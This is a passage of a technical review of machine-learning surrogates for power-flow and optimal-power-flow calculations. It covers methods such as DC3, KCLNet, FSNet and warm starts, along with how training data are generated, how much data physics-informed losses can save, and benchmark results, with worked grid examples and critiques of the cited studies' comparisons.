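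The learned start's violations come partly from stopping the iteration early, and adding rounds reduced them. After the same number of rounds, the learned start reached a smaller imbalance than the zero start. A poor start leaves a larger imbalance in the answer when the number of rounds is fixed, but it would only make the iteration take longer if it ran until the imbalance was negligible.

The researchers conclude that including physics, whether as a penalty or in the calculation itself, improved performance on most criteria. Their table supports this for the learned start, which had better accuracy and power balance than the plain network in every test, though it ran at half the speed. The table does not support the conclusion for the penalty, which made the angles less accurate in every test and improved power balance only slightly. The method with the best power balance used no learning,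 but it was no faster than the DC solver.

The study also states that the physics-informed methods did better with fewer training samples, but it gives no figures. Every result in the table comes from models trained on 100,000 samples, so the study provides little evidence about performance when data are scarce. It leaves AC grids to future work.

### Predicting some variables and computing the rest

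An optimal power flow problem has more variables than equations, so a neural network can predict some of the variables and the equations can determine the rest. In the earlier example, demand is 100 MW and the cheap generator is limited to 80 MW. If the neural network predicts 15 MW from the expensive generator, the power balance equation requires 85 MW from the cheap one. Supply matches demand whatever the neural network predicts, but here the cheap generator exceeds its limit by 5 MW.

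Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, turned this idea into a general method with two steps, completion and correction. In completion, the network predicts a set of variables z, and Newton's method finds the remaining variables w that satisfy the equations h(z, w) = 0. To train the network, the routine must know how w responds to a change in z. Differentiating the equations gives:

∂w/∂z = −(∂h/∂w)⁻¹ ∂h/∂z

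The gradient can therefore pass through the completion step without retracing each Newton iteration.

The correction step then adjusts z to reduce any breach of the limits, and w changes with it to keep the equations satisfied. In the example, each gradient step on the squared breach, with a step size of 0.1, removes a fifth of the remaining breach. DC3 uses five steps on AC grids, and after five steps in this example the cheap generator is still 1.6 MW over its limit.

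Completion guarantees that the power-flow equations hold to within the solver's tolerance, provided that Newton's method converges. It cannot converge if the neural network outputs settings for which the equations have no solution. Correction guarantees that the limits are met only if the constraints are linear and it runs for long enough. Each prediction requires a Newton solution plus the correction steps.

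Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a 57-bus AC grid, training it on about 1,000 unlabelled demand patterns. Across 100 test cases, its dispatches cost an average of 3.82, compared with 3.81 for a conventional optimiser, and the average violations rounded to zero. Three dispatches cost less than the optimum, one by 5.5%, which the researchers attribute to slight constraint violations. When they removed the completion step, the largest violation of the equations rose to 0.14.

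DC3 took 0.089 seconds on a graphics processor, about a tenth of the optimiser's 0.949 seconds. The optimiser's time is calculated as if each case had its own processor, which favours the optimiser. On the same assumption, DC3 took 0.906 seconds without the graphics processor, almost as long as the optimiser.

Completion is less useful for a power-flow surrogate. The inputs to power flow already determine every voltage, so completing a prediction would mean solving the whole problem. The surrogate can still compute line flows from its predicted voltages. This guarantees that the flows are consistent with the voltages, but not that the flows balance at each bus.

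### Projecting the output onto Kirchhoff's current law

*KCLNet* (Dogoulis, Tit and Cordy, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its graph neural network predicts line flows directly, and a final layer moves them to the nearest set of flows that balances at every bus. This balance follows from Kirchhoff's current law, under which the current entering a node equals the current leaving it.

If y is the list of predicted flows, the balance conditions at all buses form a set of linear equations, Ay + b = 0. The matrix A records which lines meet at which bus, and b contains the known power injections. The corrected flows are:

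ỹ = y − A⁺(Ay + b)

Here A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, gives the smallest change that removes the imbalance. It depends only on the topology, so an engineer can compute it in advance, though each outage requires its own pseudoinverse. The online calculation is then two matrix multiplications.

Flows can obey this law and still be wrong. Suppose three buses form a triangle of identical lines, with 90 MW entering at bus 1 and leaving at bus 3. In the DC approximation, 60 MW takes the direct line and 30 MW goes through bus 2, because that route has twice the reactance.

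| Line | True flow (MW) | Predicted flow (MW) | Flow after projection (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 to bus 3 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Bus 1 to bus 2 | 30 | 48 | 45 |
| Bus 2 to bus 3 | 30 | 42 | 45 |

The predicted flows are out of balance by 3 MW at buses 1 and 3 and by 6 MW at bus 2. After projection, every bus balances exactly, but the flow on the direct line is still 15 MW too low. If that line's limit is 50 MW, the projected flows do not show that it is overloaded. No set of voltage angles could produce these flows, because the angle difference between buses 1 and 3 would have to be twice as large along one route as along the other. Requiring both routes to give the same angle difference leaves the true flows as the only possible answer, so the projection then solves the power flow itself.

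KCLNet guarantees that its predicted active and reactive flows balance at each bus, but not that any set of voltages could produce those flows or that they stay within line limits. It also doesn't link the flows at the two ends of a line, so a line could appear to deliver more power than it receives.

Dogoulis and colleagues compared KCLNet with three other models on 14-bus and 118-bus grids, using 20,000 scenarios close to the grids' standard operating points. KCLNet's violations were zero when rounded to three decimal places in every test. It also had the lowest mean squared error on 118 buses, at 0.273. On 14 buses its error was 0.381, while another model had an error of 0.169 but large violations. The gap on the 14-bus grid was wider after the loss of one line, with errors of 0.533 and 0.199.

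The projection step can't increase this error if the projection and the error use the same units. The true flows satisfy the law, so moving the prediction to the nearest flows that satisfy it never moves it farther from the truth. In the triangle, the sum of squared errors falls slightly, from 693 to 675. But training with the projection produces a different network. When the researchers trained KCLNet without the projection, giving up the exact guarantee, the error fell slightly in three of four tests, and the violation score was only about 0.04.

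### Correcting or retraining at the moment of use

A calculation can also reduce all of a prediction's violations together. In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) add up the squared violations of every equation and limit, then minimise the total, starting from the network's complete prediction. They prove that this reaches a feasible point, if one exists, under certain conditions. One of these, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires the total to have a nonzero slope everywhere except at its minimum.

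Power-flow equations can fail this condition. The two-bus grid has two solutions for a load of 0.6. At a point between them, at about V = 0.63 and d = 37 degrees, the slope is zero even though the line would deliver 0.76 instead of 0.6. A minimisation that starts near this point may make slow progress or end at the low-voltage solution. The proof therefore gives no general guarantee for AC grids.

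Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on synthetic problems with 100 variables rather than on grids. It left almost no constraint violations, even on problems that didn't meet the conditions of the proof. On the convex problems, DC3 satisfied the equations but violated the limits. On the non-convex ones, it sometimes diverged because Newton's method failed during completion. When solving smooth non-convex problems one at a time, FSNet on a GPU was 2.7 to 117 times as fast as a conventional solver on a CPU.

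In *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates*, Dogoulis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) retrain a small part of the network for each new case. A few gradient steps reduce the power imbalance and any breaches of limits before the network gives its final answer, but they don't guarantee that the answer satisfies any of the power-flow equations. On a 1,354-bus grid, this refinement cut one network's root-mean-square imbalance in active power from 56.0 to 1.35, but the largest breach of a line limit fell only from 831 to 429. The refinement also used up much of the time saved over Newton-Raphson. The networks alone took 0.2 to 3 milliseconds per case, the refined versions 15 to 33, and Newton-Raphson 19 to 69.

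Penalising limit violations is also questionable in a power-flow calculation, because a real grid state can violate a limit and the operator needs to know when it does. In the two-bus grid at a load of 0.6, the penalty would push a correct prediction of 0.949 up towards a minimum of 0.95 and hide the violation.

For dispatch, Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, train a network to predict the next adjustment instead of the final settings. After each adjustment, measurements or a power-flow solver supply the actual voltages and currents, so the next adjustment can respond to any error. If the process starts close enough to a local optimum and roughly within the limits, no monitored voltage can exceed its upper limit by more than:

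ε + 2E + ‖Γ‖ε_NN / β

ε is the largest measurement error, E is the largest error of the linear grid model used in training, and Γ describes how voltages respond to the generators in that model. ε_NN is the network's largest error, and β is a controller setting. An engineer can tighten the limits in advance by this amount. However, the proof assumes a bound on the network's error and doesn't establish one for the trained network.

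On a 93-node distribution grid, voltages rose slightly above the limit for short periods. A network that predicted the final settings directly broke the limit more often, despite having 80,000 training samples rather than 60,000. One adjustment took 2.6 milliseconds. Computing a full dispatch without measurements took up to 0.236 seconds because every adjustment needed a power-flow solution. A conventional optimiser took 0.771 seconds.

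### Using the prediction only as a starting point

Using the prediction as the starting point for a conventional solver, known as a warm start, gives the strongest guarantee. If the solver converges, the result satisfies the power-flow equations to the solver's tolerance and, in optimal power flow, every limit as well. However, the solver may not converge, and the starting point can affect which solution it reaches. In the two-bus grid, Newton-Raphson will converge to the low-voltage solution if it starts close enough to that solution.

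Running a conventional solver to get this guarantee removes most of the speed advantage. In *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning* (2026), the network alone was 535 and 233 times as fast as Newton-Raphson on two test systems, but using its output as a warm start reduced the solver's runtime by only 16% and 20%. The warm start was more useful for reliability, increasing the convergence rate under raised load by 40% in one of the systems, compared with a flat start.

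Such gains depend on the starting point used for comparison. In *Data driven approach towards more efficient Newton-Raphson power flow calculation* (2025), Newton-Raphson failed on all 100 test cases when it started with every voltage and angle at zero. At zero voltage, changing an angle has no effect on power, so the Jacobian is singular and the method can't compute its first correction. An ordinary flat start sets the voltages to 1.0 instead.

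A more accurate prediction can be a worse starting point for a Newton-Raphson solver. Bose and colleagues proved that the minimum number of iterations depends on the direction of the prediction's error as well as its size. On a 14-bus grid, they held the size constant, and the number of iterations still changed with the direction. Training a network to minimise its distance from the solution ignores this direction. Close to voltage collapse, the solver converges from a smaller region, and it can fail from starting points learned from stable cases.

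Warm starts are harder to use in optimal power flow, where the standard solvers are interior-point methods. These add a barrier to the cost that rises steeply near every limit, then weaken it step by step. The cheapest dispatch usually lies on several limits, where the barrier is steepest, so it is a poor place to start. Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, measured the effect on 50 test cases for a 118-bus grid:

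| Starting information | Mean solver iterations |
|---|---|
| Solver's default, the midpoint of each variable's range | 22.6 |
| Exact optimal dispatch and voltages | 23.7 |
| The same, plus exact dual variables for the equations | 12.4 |
| The same, plus exact dual variables for the limits | 4.7 |
| The same, plus the final barrier strength | 3.3 |
| All of these, predicted by the WARP network | 5.4 |

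Even a perfect prediction of the dispatch and voltages did not help the solver. The savings came from the dual variables, which show which limits matter at the optimum. Earlier studies reported 30–46% fewer iterations from predicting the dispatch and voltages alone, but according to Suri and colleagues, those studies used a flat start as the baseline instead of the solver's better default.

Taheri and Molzahn (2026), in *Not All Warm Starts Help*, measured solution times on 18 grids of up to 30,000 buses. Starting from the exact dispatch and voltages reduced the median time by 14.3%, and adding all the dual variables increased the saving to 47.6%. The 14.3% saving looks better than WARP's result partly because their baseline started from the values stored in each test case, not the midpoint. Starting from a DC solution gave no significant saving once they included the time to compute it.

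Incomplete starting points often slowed the solution. Taheri and Molzahn tried 14 combinations that supplied only some of the dispatch and voltage variables along with dual variables, and 12 of them increased the median solution time. The worst, which supplied only the generators' active power, nearly tripled it. On the largest grid, the complete set cut the time from 165 to 38 seconds. All these starts used values from an earlier solution of the same case, so a trained network could at best approach these savings.

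## How much training data physics can replace

Whether physical equations can reduce a surrogate's need for training data depends on which data are scarce. The power-flow equations can in principle replace solved cases, because they contain the same information as a solver's answer, but they cannot replace recordings of how a particular solar inverter reacts to a fault, which they do not describe.

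### Slow calculations, rare events and rare states

Solved cases are scarce when each one takes a long time to calculate, which is seldom a problem for power flow on a small grid. Conrad, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Training Dataset Size for ML Load Flow Surrogates*, needed about 143 seconds to run Newton-Raphson 10,000 times on a five-bus grid. At that rate, 500,000 cases would take about two hours. Optimal power flow is slower, and Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Optimal Power Flow Based on Physical-Model-Integrated Neural Network*, needed about one second per solved case on a 57-bus grid. PGLearn, a public collection of solved dispatch problems, took 1,245 processor-core-days to generate, according to *GENCO* (2026).

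Recordings of real disturbances are scarce because engineers have to wait for a disturbance to occur. Tripathi, Mohsenzadeh Yazdi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Physics-Informed Learning to Model Synchro-Waveform Dynamics* that collecting enough recordings to train a model of one inverter can take months. A simulator could produce any number of faults, but it would need an accurate model of the inverter, which the recordings are meant to help build.

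Stressed states can be scarce even in a very large dataset. In the two-bus grid, the voltage falls below 0.8 only for loads above 0.96. If an engineer draws 1,000 loads evenly between 0 and 1.0, only about 40 will be above 0.96, although voltages below 0.8 make up almost a third of the voltage range. Even a million cases will include no outages if every line is in service in all of them.

### How engineers make synthetic data

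*Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025) describes the usual way to generate training data. Researchers take the normal loads of a standard test grid, vary each one at random by up to 50%, solve every resulting case and keep those that converge. They draw the loads by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each load evenly over its range.

This covers the range of each load but not the range of total demand. Suppose 100 equal loads vary independently between 50% and 150% of normal. High and low values mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of total demand is only 2.9%, and in only about one case in 2,000 does the total differ from normal by more than 10%. The dataset would contain almost no cases like a cold evening, when demand is high everywhere. *GENCO* therefore counts a dataset's loads as diverse only if they go beyond such independent variations and beyond scaling all loads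 together.

Drawing active and reactive demand independently can also produce combinations that are unusual for real loads. Conrad and colleagues drew active demand from 0 to 99 MW and reactive demand from 0 to 99 MVAr at each load bus, so reactive demand exceeds active demand in about half of the draws.

Discarding unsolved cases biases the dataset towards easy ones. Suppose the loads in the two-bus grid range evenly from 0 to 1.2. Loads above 1.0 have no solution, so they are dropped from the dataset, along with any just below 1.0 on which the solver fails. The network is therefore never trained on an example of voltage collapse. A dispatch dataset loses more cases, because those it keeps must also respect every limit. With a minimum voltage of 0.95, only loads up to 0.593 would remain, about half of those drawn. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) filters its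 50,000 load patterns in this way. If the test set goes through the same filter, the reported error also leaves out the hardest cases.

Rivera and colleagues avoid part of this bias. When they generate cases, they remove the limits on line flows, reactive generation and the voltages at load buses, so overloaded lines and low voltages stay in the data. The data still exclude cases with no solution. An engineer could train the network to recognise these as a separate class, but that class would also include some solvable cases for which the calculation failed.

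A generative model can produce additional training cases without a solver. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. Enforcing the power-flow equations during generation reduced the power imbalances left by neural networks trained on the examples, but the imbalances were still larger than those left by networks trained on solved cases.

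### Choosing which cases to solve

If labels are hard to obtain, an engineer can add them where the network is weakest. Hu and Zhang show this in a three-bus dispatch problem. A cheap generator supplies the whole load until it reaches its limit, at a load of 3.84 per unit, and a more expensive one supplies the rest. A plot of either generator's optimal output against load therefore has a sharp corner at 3.84. A network trained on four random cases, none of them near this corner, rounds it off and gets the dispatch wrong there. The number of such corners can grow exponentially with the number of limits, so random sampling will miss many of them on a larger grid.

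The method starts with a neural network trained on random cases. It then searches for load patterns that have a feasible dispatch but for which the neural network's answer breaks a limit. The search changes the loads step by step in the direction that increases the violation, with a heavy penalty for leaving the feasible range. A conventional solver labels these patterns, training continues on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until the search finds no violations above a threshold.

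Hu and Zhang compared this search with random sampling, using the same network and loss function. The median violation score fell from 6 to 3.2 on a 30-bus grid, from 12.5 to 6.1 on 57 buses and from 60 to 25 on 118 buses. Finding a case took 0.056 seconds and labelling it took about a second. Total training time rose by 4–8%. The search can miss violations because it follows the slope from existing training cases and may stop at a local peak. On the 118-bus grid, the final network still broke limits by an average of 21 MW.

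Other methods choose cases by which limits are binding (exactly reached) at the optimum. OPF-Learn, a public dataset used in *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, is designed to include as many different combinations of binding limits as possible. In *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) use these combinations to decide what to sample next. They report better accuracy on new cases than existing sampling methods with the same training budget.

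An engineer can also train on approximate labels. In *Physics-Informed Gradient Estimation for Accelerating Deep Learning based AC-OPF*, Chen, Bose and Zhang (2025) solve only 100 cases and fit a ridge regression to them, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. They use the regression to label thousands of other load patterns. These labels may be neither optimal nor feasible, so they mainly guide early training. After that, the loss also includes generation cost and limit violations, and a power-flow calculation supplies the remaining variables. Chen and colleagues report that the trained network gives feasible, nearly optimal dispatches on grids of up to 9,241 buses.

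Most of the information about the optimum must come from that second stage. A linear model fitted to 100 cases cannot reproduce the corner in the three-bus example, and it has no information about a limit that never binds in those cases.

### Learning curves on a five-bus grid

Conrad and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg measured how accuracy improves with dataset size. They trained three kinds of neural network on 500 to 500,000 solved cases for a five-bus grid with a fixed topology. One was a plain network with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The other two were graph neural networks, one that pooled information from all buses before predicting and one that made a separate prediction for each bus.

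Dataset size had the largest and most consistent effect on accuracy, and larger datasets also reduced the variation between runs. Each network's three best runs all used 500,000 cases. At that size, the lowest mean squared errors, in standardised units, were 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the pooled graph network, 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other graph network and 11.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the plain one, so architecture changed the error by a factor of two. The graph networks were about 100 times slower than the plain network and only about four times as fast as Newton-Raphson.

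Some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from longer training. Every network trained for at most 50 passes through its dataset, so with the same batch size, a network trained on 500,000 cases could receive 1,000 times as many weight updates as one trained on 500. Giving the networks with small datasets the same number of updates would separate the two effects.

None of these networks had a physical equation in its loss function. Conrad and colleagues expect physics-informed losses to reduce the need for data, but leave testing this to future work.

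### Adding the equations on a 57-bus grid

Parodi, Oneto and colleagues (2023) had already run such a test on a larger grid, the IEEE 57-bus system, in *Physics Informed Data Driven Techniques for Power Flow Analysis*. They trained plain and penalised networks on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 solved cases. A third version also applied the penalty at unlabelled points, made by adding random noise to the labelled inputs. The table gives the average percentage error in voltages and currents.

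| Solved cases | Plain network | With penalty | With penalty and unlabelled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.68 | 4.68 | 3.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The penalty reduced the error by 18% with 100 labelled cases, 57% with 1,000 and 48% with 10,000, so its relative benefit was smallest when data were scarcest. By contrast, the unlabelled points removed a further 18% of the error with 100 labelled cases but only 2% with 10,000, probably because 10,000 labelled cases already cover the range well.

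Interpolating between the plain network's errors on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of how much data the physics saves. With 1,000 training cases, the penalised network is about as accurate as a plain one would be with 5,000, or with 7,000 if the penalised network also uses unlabelled points. With 100 cases, the equivalents are only about 125 and 160. Even the best version is wrong by almost 4% at that size, so the equations did not make a very small dataset sufficient.

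The penalty helped much more here than in the experiments by Okoyomon and colleagues, where it brought no detectable gain in voltage accuracy. The task was narrower, with one fixed grid and every input within 20 MW or 20 MVAr of its normal value. The neural network received the reactive power at every bus, including the generator buses, where an ordinary power flow has to calculate it. It also predicted both currents and voltages, which makes one of the penalised equations linear and probably easier to learn.

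Parodi and colleagues criticise two kinds of unfair comparison in earlier work. Some studies give the physics-informed model a different architecture from the plain one. Others use the same architecture but tune it only for the plain model, which can put the physics-informed one at a disadvantage. Parodi and colleagues tuned each version separately. With 10,000 cases, the penalised networks had 3,162 hidden units and 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 1,291 and 2,000 for the plain network. They also searched 32 times as many settings for the penalised network, because they had to choose how the penalty weight should grow during training.

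Their speed comparison is less convincing. They give the conventional solver's time as 15 seconds, but in experiments by Dogoulis and colleagues, Newton-Raphson took less than 0.07 seconds per case on a 1,354-bus grid.

*Physics Informed Machine Learning for Power Flow Analysis*, a follow-up by Parodi, Ferro and colleagues (2026), tested accuracy outside the training range on two distribution grids, using 700 solved cases for each. Training inputs were at most 20 MW or MVAr away from their normal values, while every input in the out-of-range test was 20 to 30 away. The table again gives average percentage errors.

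| Method | 17 buses, inside range | 17 buses, outside | 85 buses, inside range | 85 buses, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.55 | 5.31 | 0.45 | 5.45 |
| With penalty | 0.49 | 5.26 | 0.38 | 5.34 |
| With penalty and unlabelled points | 0.47 | 4.49 | 0.34 | 2.98 |
| The same, plus a solver for part of the grid | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.16 | 1.13 |

The penalty alone reduced errors by 11% and 16% inside the training range but by no more than 3% outside it. Unlabelled points helped more outside that range, especially on the larger grid. The added noise can move these points beyond the labelled cases, so the network may already have trained on the equations there.

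The largest gain came in the last version, where the network learns only the part of the grid that contains loops and a conventional optimiser calculates the branches attached to it. On the 17-bus grid, the loop has four buses, so the optimiser handles the other 13. The time per prediction rose from 0.03 to 3.6 milliseconds.

### Learning inverter behaviour from a few disturbances

Tripathi and colleagues used recorded disturbances instead of solved power flows to predict the change in an inverter's current, Δi, from the change in voltage at its terminal, Δv₁. An inverter connects a solar plant, wind farm or battery to the grid, and its controls react to a disturbance within a fraction of a cycle. Waveform measurement units capture this reaction by sampling voltage and current thousands of times per second.

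The data-only model is a small neural network trained on recorded voltages and currents. The physics-informed model adds a penalty based on the line between the inverter and the grid:

Δv₂ = Δv₁ − R Δi − L dΔi/dt

R and L are the line's resistance and inductance, and Δv₂ is the change in voltage at its grid end. Of the 80 events, 20 were used for testing, 10 for validation and up to 50 for training. The table gives the mean squared error in current at 128 samples per cycle for two experiments, one with R and L known and one in which the network had to learn them.

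| Training events | Line known: data only | Line known: with circuit equation | Line unknown: data only | Line unknown: with circuit equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.11 | 9.30 | 22.99 | 14.53 |
| 5 | 19.06 | 8.85 | 15.39 | 10.38 |
| 10 | 14.56 | 8.87 | 13.04 | 9.68 |
| 20 | 10.83 | 8.85 | 11.28 | 9.70 |
| 50 | 9.56 | 8.00 | 8.29 | 8.30 |

When the line was known, the circuit equation cut the error by 58% with three events and by 16% with 50. Tripathi and colleagues estimate that the data-only model needed seven to nine times as many events to reach a comparable error. When the line was unknown, it needed 2.3 to 5.7 times as many, depending on the sampling rate.

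The advantage at 50 events may be due to chance. The data-only model does not use R and L, so its method and set-up were the same in both experiments, yet its error at 50 events was 9.56 in one and 8.29 in the other. That difference is almost as large as the gain from the circuit equation. With an unknown line, the gain at 50 events disappeared at two of the three sampling rates.

The physics-informed model also had two advantages besides the equation. It trained on the grid-side voltage Δv₂, which the data-only model never received, and the researchers used the 10 validation events to choose its penalty weight separately for each training size. With only three training events, those 10 are a lot of extra data. A fairer baseline would also receive Δv₂, for instance as another quantity to predict, and have its settings tuned on the validation events.

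It is unclear what the equation itself adds, since the training events already include the correct current. If the recordings satisfy the equation exactly, a predicted current with error e leaves a residual of R e + L de/dt. The penalty therefore applies to the same error again, along with its rate of change, and adds no new disturbances. If the recordings are noisy, the equation would also provide an independent check on the measured current. In both cases, the equation describes the line, not the inverter's controls.

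When the network had to learn the line's resistance (R) and inductance (L), it could predict currents accurately and still get these values wrong. The true values were 10 ohms and 0.2 millihenries. With 50 events at the lowest sampling rate, the network learned 6.4 ohms and 1.18 millihenries, even though its error in current was lower than with fewer events. Such values need to be checked before an engineer reuses them in another grid calculation.

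### A controlled comparison outside power grids

The most careful comparison on very small datasets covers heat and fluid flow rather than power grids. Katsuba, Rudenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime*, gave each method between 20 and 1,000 labels and repeated every test with ten random selections. One problem was heat spreading along a line, and the other three involved water displacing oil in porous rock, where the boundary between the fluids is sharp and irregular.

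The researchers compared physics-informed networks with XGBoost, support-vector regression and Gaussian-process regression, which predicts new values by assuming that nearby points have similar values. The conventional methods were strong baselines because they were tuned for every dataset, with 96 settings tried each for XGBoost and support-vector regression and 20 for Gaussian-process regression.

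The table shows R² for predictions of the last 30% of the time period by models trained on 50 labels, none of which came from that 30%. The weighted networks adjust the importance of the equations during training. The Gaussian process was the best conventional method in every row.

| Problem | Physics-informed network, fixed weights | Best weighted network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
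| Flow, moderately varied rock | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Flow, highly varied rock | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.293 |
| Flow with varying fluid properties | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.216 |

With 20 or 50 labels, at least one physics-informed network beat every conventional method in each of the 16 comparisons. On the heat problem, the Gaussian process became more accurate than the networks as labels were added, from 100 labels for times after the labelled period and from 500 for times within it, though never by more than 0.014 in R². The temperature varies smoothly, so enough points determine it without the equation. On the flow problems, the networks were still more accurate at 1,000 labels, because smooth interpolation blurs the boundary between the fluids.

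Besides the labels, the networks' training used the equations, the initial state and the boundary conditions, and it enforced the equations throughout the later period. This additional information can determine the whole solution without any labels. The Gaussian process had only the labelled points, so the comparison measures the value of knowing the physics and does not show that neural networks learn better from small datasets.

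These results carry over to grids only in part. Each label is the state at one place and time, not a whole simulation, so using 20 labels does not mean running only 20 simulations. In the fourth problem, the test points differed from the training points but came from the same 100 combinations of fluid properties. A grid surrogate has to handle new combinations of demand and generation, often with hundreds of inputs, and Katsuba and colleagues did not test anything comparable.

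Adjusting the weights also made some results less reliable. With 20 labels in highly varied rock, the fixed-weight network had an average R² of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.04, while the two weighted versions averaged 0.33 and 0.45 with standard deviations of about 0.4. A few of the weighted versions' runs were worse than predicting the average.

### When the saving is real

Equations save the most data when they hold exactly, largely determine the answer and apply at points without labels. Approximate physics may not help at all. Pavlík, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2026), in *The Utility of Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Solar Power Production Forecasting*, tested this on forecasts for 3,713 solar installations, a different task from imitating a grid calculation. They gave a neural network the output of a standard model of panel efficiency and trained it to predict that model's error.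 The combination was no better than a plain network, even with 1/10,000 of the training data, or roughly 250 daily records. With that little data, the efficiency model alone was competitive with both networks. Researchers who don't also test the physical model alone can therefore mistake its accuracy for a benefit of combining it with a network.

A simple statistical baseline matters for the same reason. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, linear regression had the lowest prediction error with 1,000 samples, and the neural networks overtook it only with more data.

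The amount of training data that physics can replace also depends on what a study measures. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* reports results on a 118-bus dispatch problem for a physics-informed network trained on 4,000 samples and a plain network trained on 40,000. The physics-informed network exceeded generator limits by 0.02 MW, compared with 0.84 MW for the plain network, which suggests that physics reduced the data needed by more than a factor of ten. But its prediction error was 12 times as large, at 4.73% compared with 0.39%, so the results show no reduction by that measure.

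When labels come from a solver, a fair comparison should also give both methods the same computing time. With 50 labels, the physics-informed networks of Katsuba and colleagues took at least 39 minutes to train on a graphics processor, while the conventional methods took about a minute or less on an ordinary processor, including tuning. If each label takes one second to compute, a solver could label more than 2,300 additional dispatch cases in 39 minutes, and these might improve a plain network more than the equations would. Extra computing time cannot produce more recordings of real faults, so slow training is easier to justify when the data are such recordings.

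## Dispatch surrogates with few samples and under heavy load

Studies of dispatch surrogates use different grids, data and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *ML-OPF-Bench*, released in October 2026, tests 11 methods for DC optimal power flow and 12 for AC on the same 30-, 118- and 300-bus grids, with the same training cases for each grid. Its experiments cover training with few cases and demand far above the training range, two situations in which physical equations ought to help.

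### From predicted settings to a network state

An AC surrogate in the benchmark predicts the active power of every generator except the slack generator, and the voltage at each generator bus. A Newton-Raphson power flow then calculates the slack generator's output, all reactive power, the remaining voltages and the line flows. If the calculation converges, power balances at every bus, as with DC3's completion step, and prediction errors show up as breached limits. In the DC version, the slack output follows from total demand, and a fixed matrix gives the line flows.

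Some of the networks also predict reactive power, but the benchmark replaces those predictions with power-flow results, which can increase the error. For a network trained on the KKT conditions, the error in reactive power on the 118-bus grid rose from 3.1% to 8.4% after the power flow. The power flow finds the state that follows from the predicted settings, and that state can be farther from the optimum than the network's own, physically inconsistent prediction.

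Each method receives four scores. Prediction error is the average absolute error in active power, as a percentage of average generator output. The violation score averages the largest breach of each type of limit in each test case over all cases, then adds up the averages. It mixes units, so a score of 0.1 could mean a generator 10 MW over its limit or a line 10% over its rating. The other two scores are the difference in cost from the optimum and the computing time per case.

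The benchmark groups the methods into data-driven, physics-informed and hybrid families. The data-driven methods are linear regression, a plain neural network and a graph neural network, all of which learn only to match solved cases. Most physics-informed methods add penalties to the training loss, with fixed weights, adaptive multipliers or KKT conditions. This family also includes a network trained without labels, a version of that network trained with a few labels, and a reinforcement-learning method. The hybrid methods do further calculations after the prediction. For DC, one method projects the predicted dispatch onto the nearest dispatch that respects every limit. For AC, one method fixes excessive reactive outputs at their limits and repeats the power flow, while feasibility recovery runs a full optimal power flow whenever the predicted dispatch breaks a limit. A fourth hybrid method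 predicts which limits will be binding and then solves a linear problem.

### Results under familiar conditions

For the main comparison, each method had 10,000 training cases per grid, in which loads varied around their normal values with a standard deviation of 12%. The table gives AC results for seven methods.

| Method | Error, 118 buses | Violation score, 118 buses | Error, 300 buses | Violation score, 300 buses |
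|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.52% | 0.093 | 4.57% | 0.572 |
| Plain network | 0.31% | 0.076 | 4.00% | 0.451 |
| Fixed penalty | 1.09% | 0.078 | 10.72% | 0.686 |
| Adaptive multipliers | 1.34% | 0.118 | 8.07% | 2.692 |
| KKT conditions | 0.67% | 0.115 | 4.15% | 1.128 |
| Reactive-power correction | 0.27% | 0.073 | 3.21% | 0.305 |
| Feasibility recovery | 0.00% | 0.000 | 1.18% | 0.074 |

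On these two grids, no physics-informed method had a lower error or violation score than the plain network. On the DC problem, physics-informed losses did better. With 300 buses, the plain network's violation score was 0.991, compared with 0.550 for the fixed penalty, 0.185 for adaptive multipliers and 0.018 for the network trained without labels. However, the dispatches produced with adaptive multipliers cost 0.9% more than the optimum, and the network trained without labels had a prediction error of 4.6%, compared with 1.8% for the plain network.

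The benchmark's ranking is less informative than these scores. It puts a method in the top group if no other method is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one, so the fastest method always qualifies. On the 300-bus AC grid, the reinforcement-learning method reached the top group despite an error of 27.5% because it was 0.07 milliseconds faster than the next-fastest method.

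### Why cost can hide a bad dispatch

On the 300-bus DC grid, the dispatches from linear regression cost on average 0.003% less than the optimum, but their largest violation of a non-slack generator's limit averaged 44 MW and their worst line overload averaged 4–5%.

Total cost is a weak indicator of where the power comes from. Moving 50 MW between two generators with the same price leaves the cost unchanged but may overload a line. The benchmark also averages signed differences, so savings in one case cancel extra costs in another. In the earlier two-generator example, the optimum of 80 MW and 20 MW costs 1,400 per hour. A dispatch of 75 and 25 costs 1,500, and one of 85 and 15 costs 1,300 but exceeds the cheap generator's limit. The cost gaps of these two bad dispatches average to zero. The limits keep the optimum from being cheaper, so a negative gap usually means that the dispatch breaks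 one.

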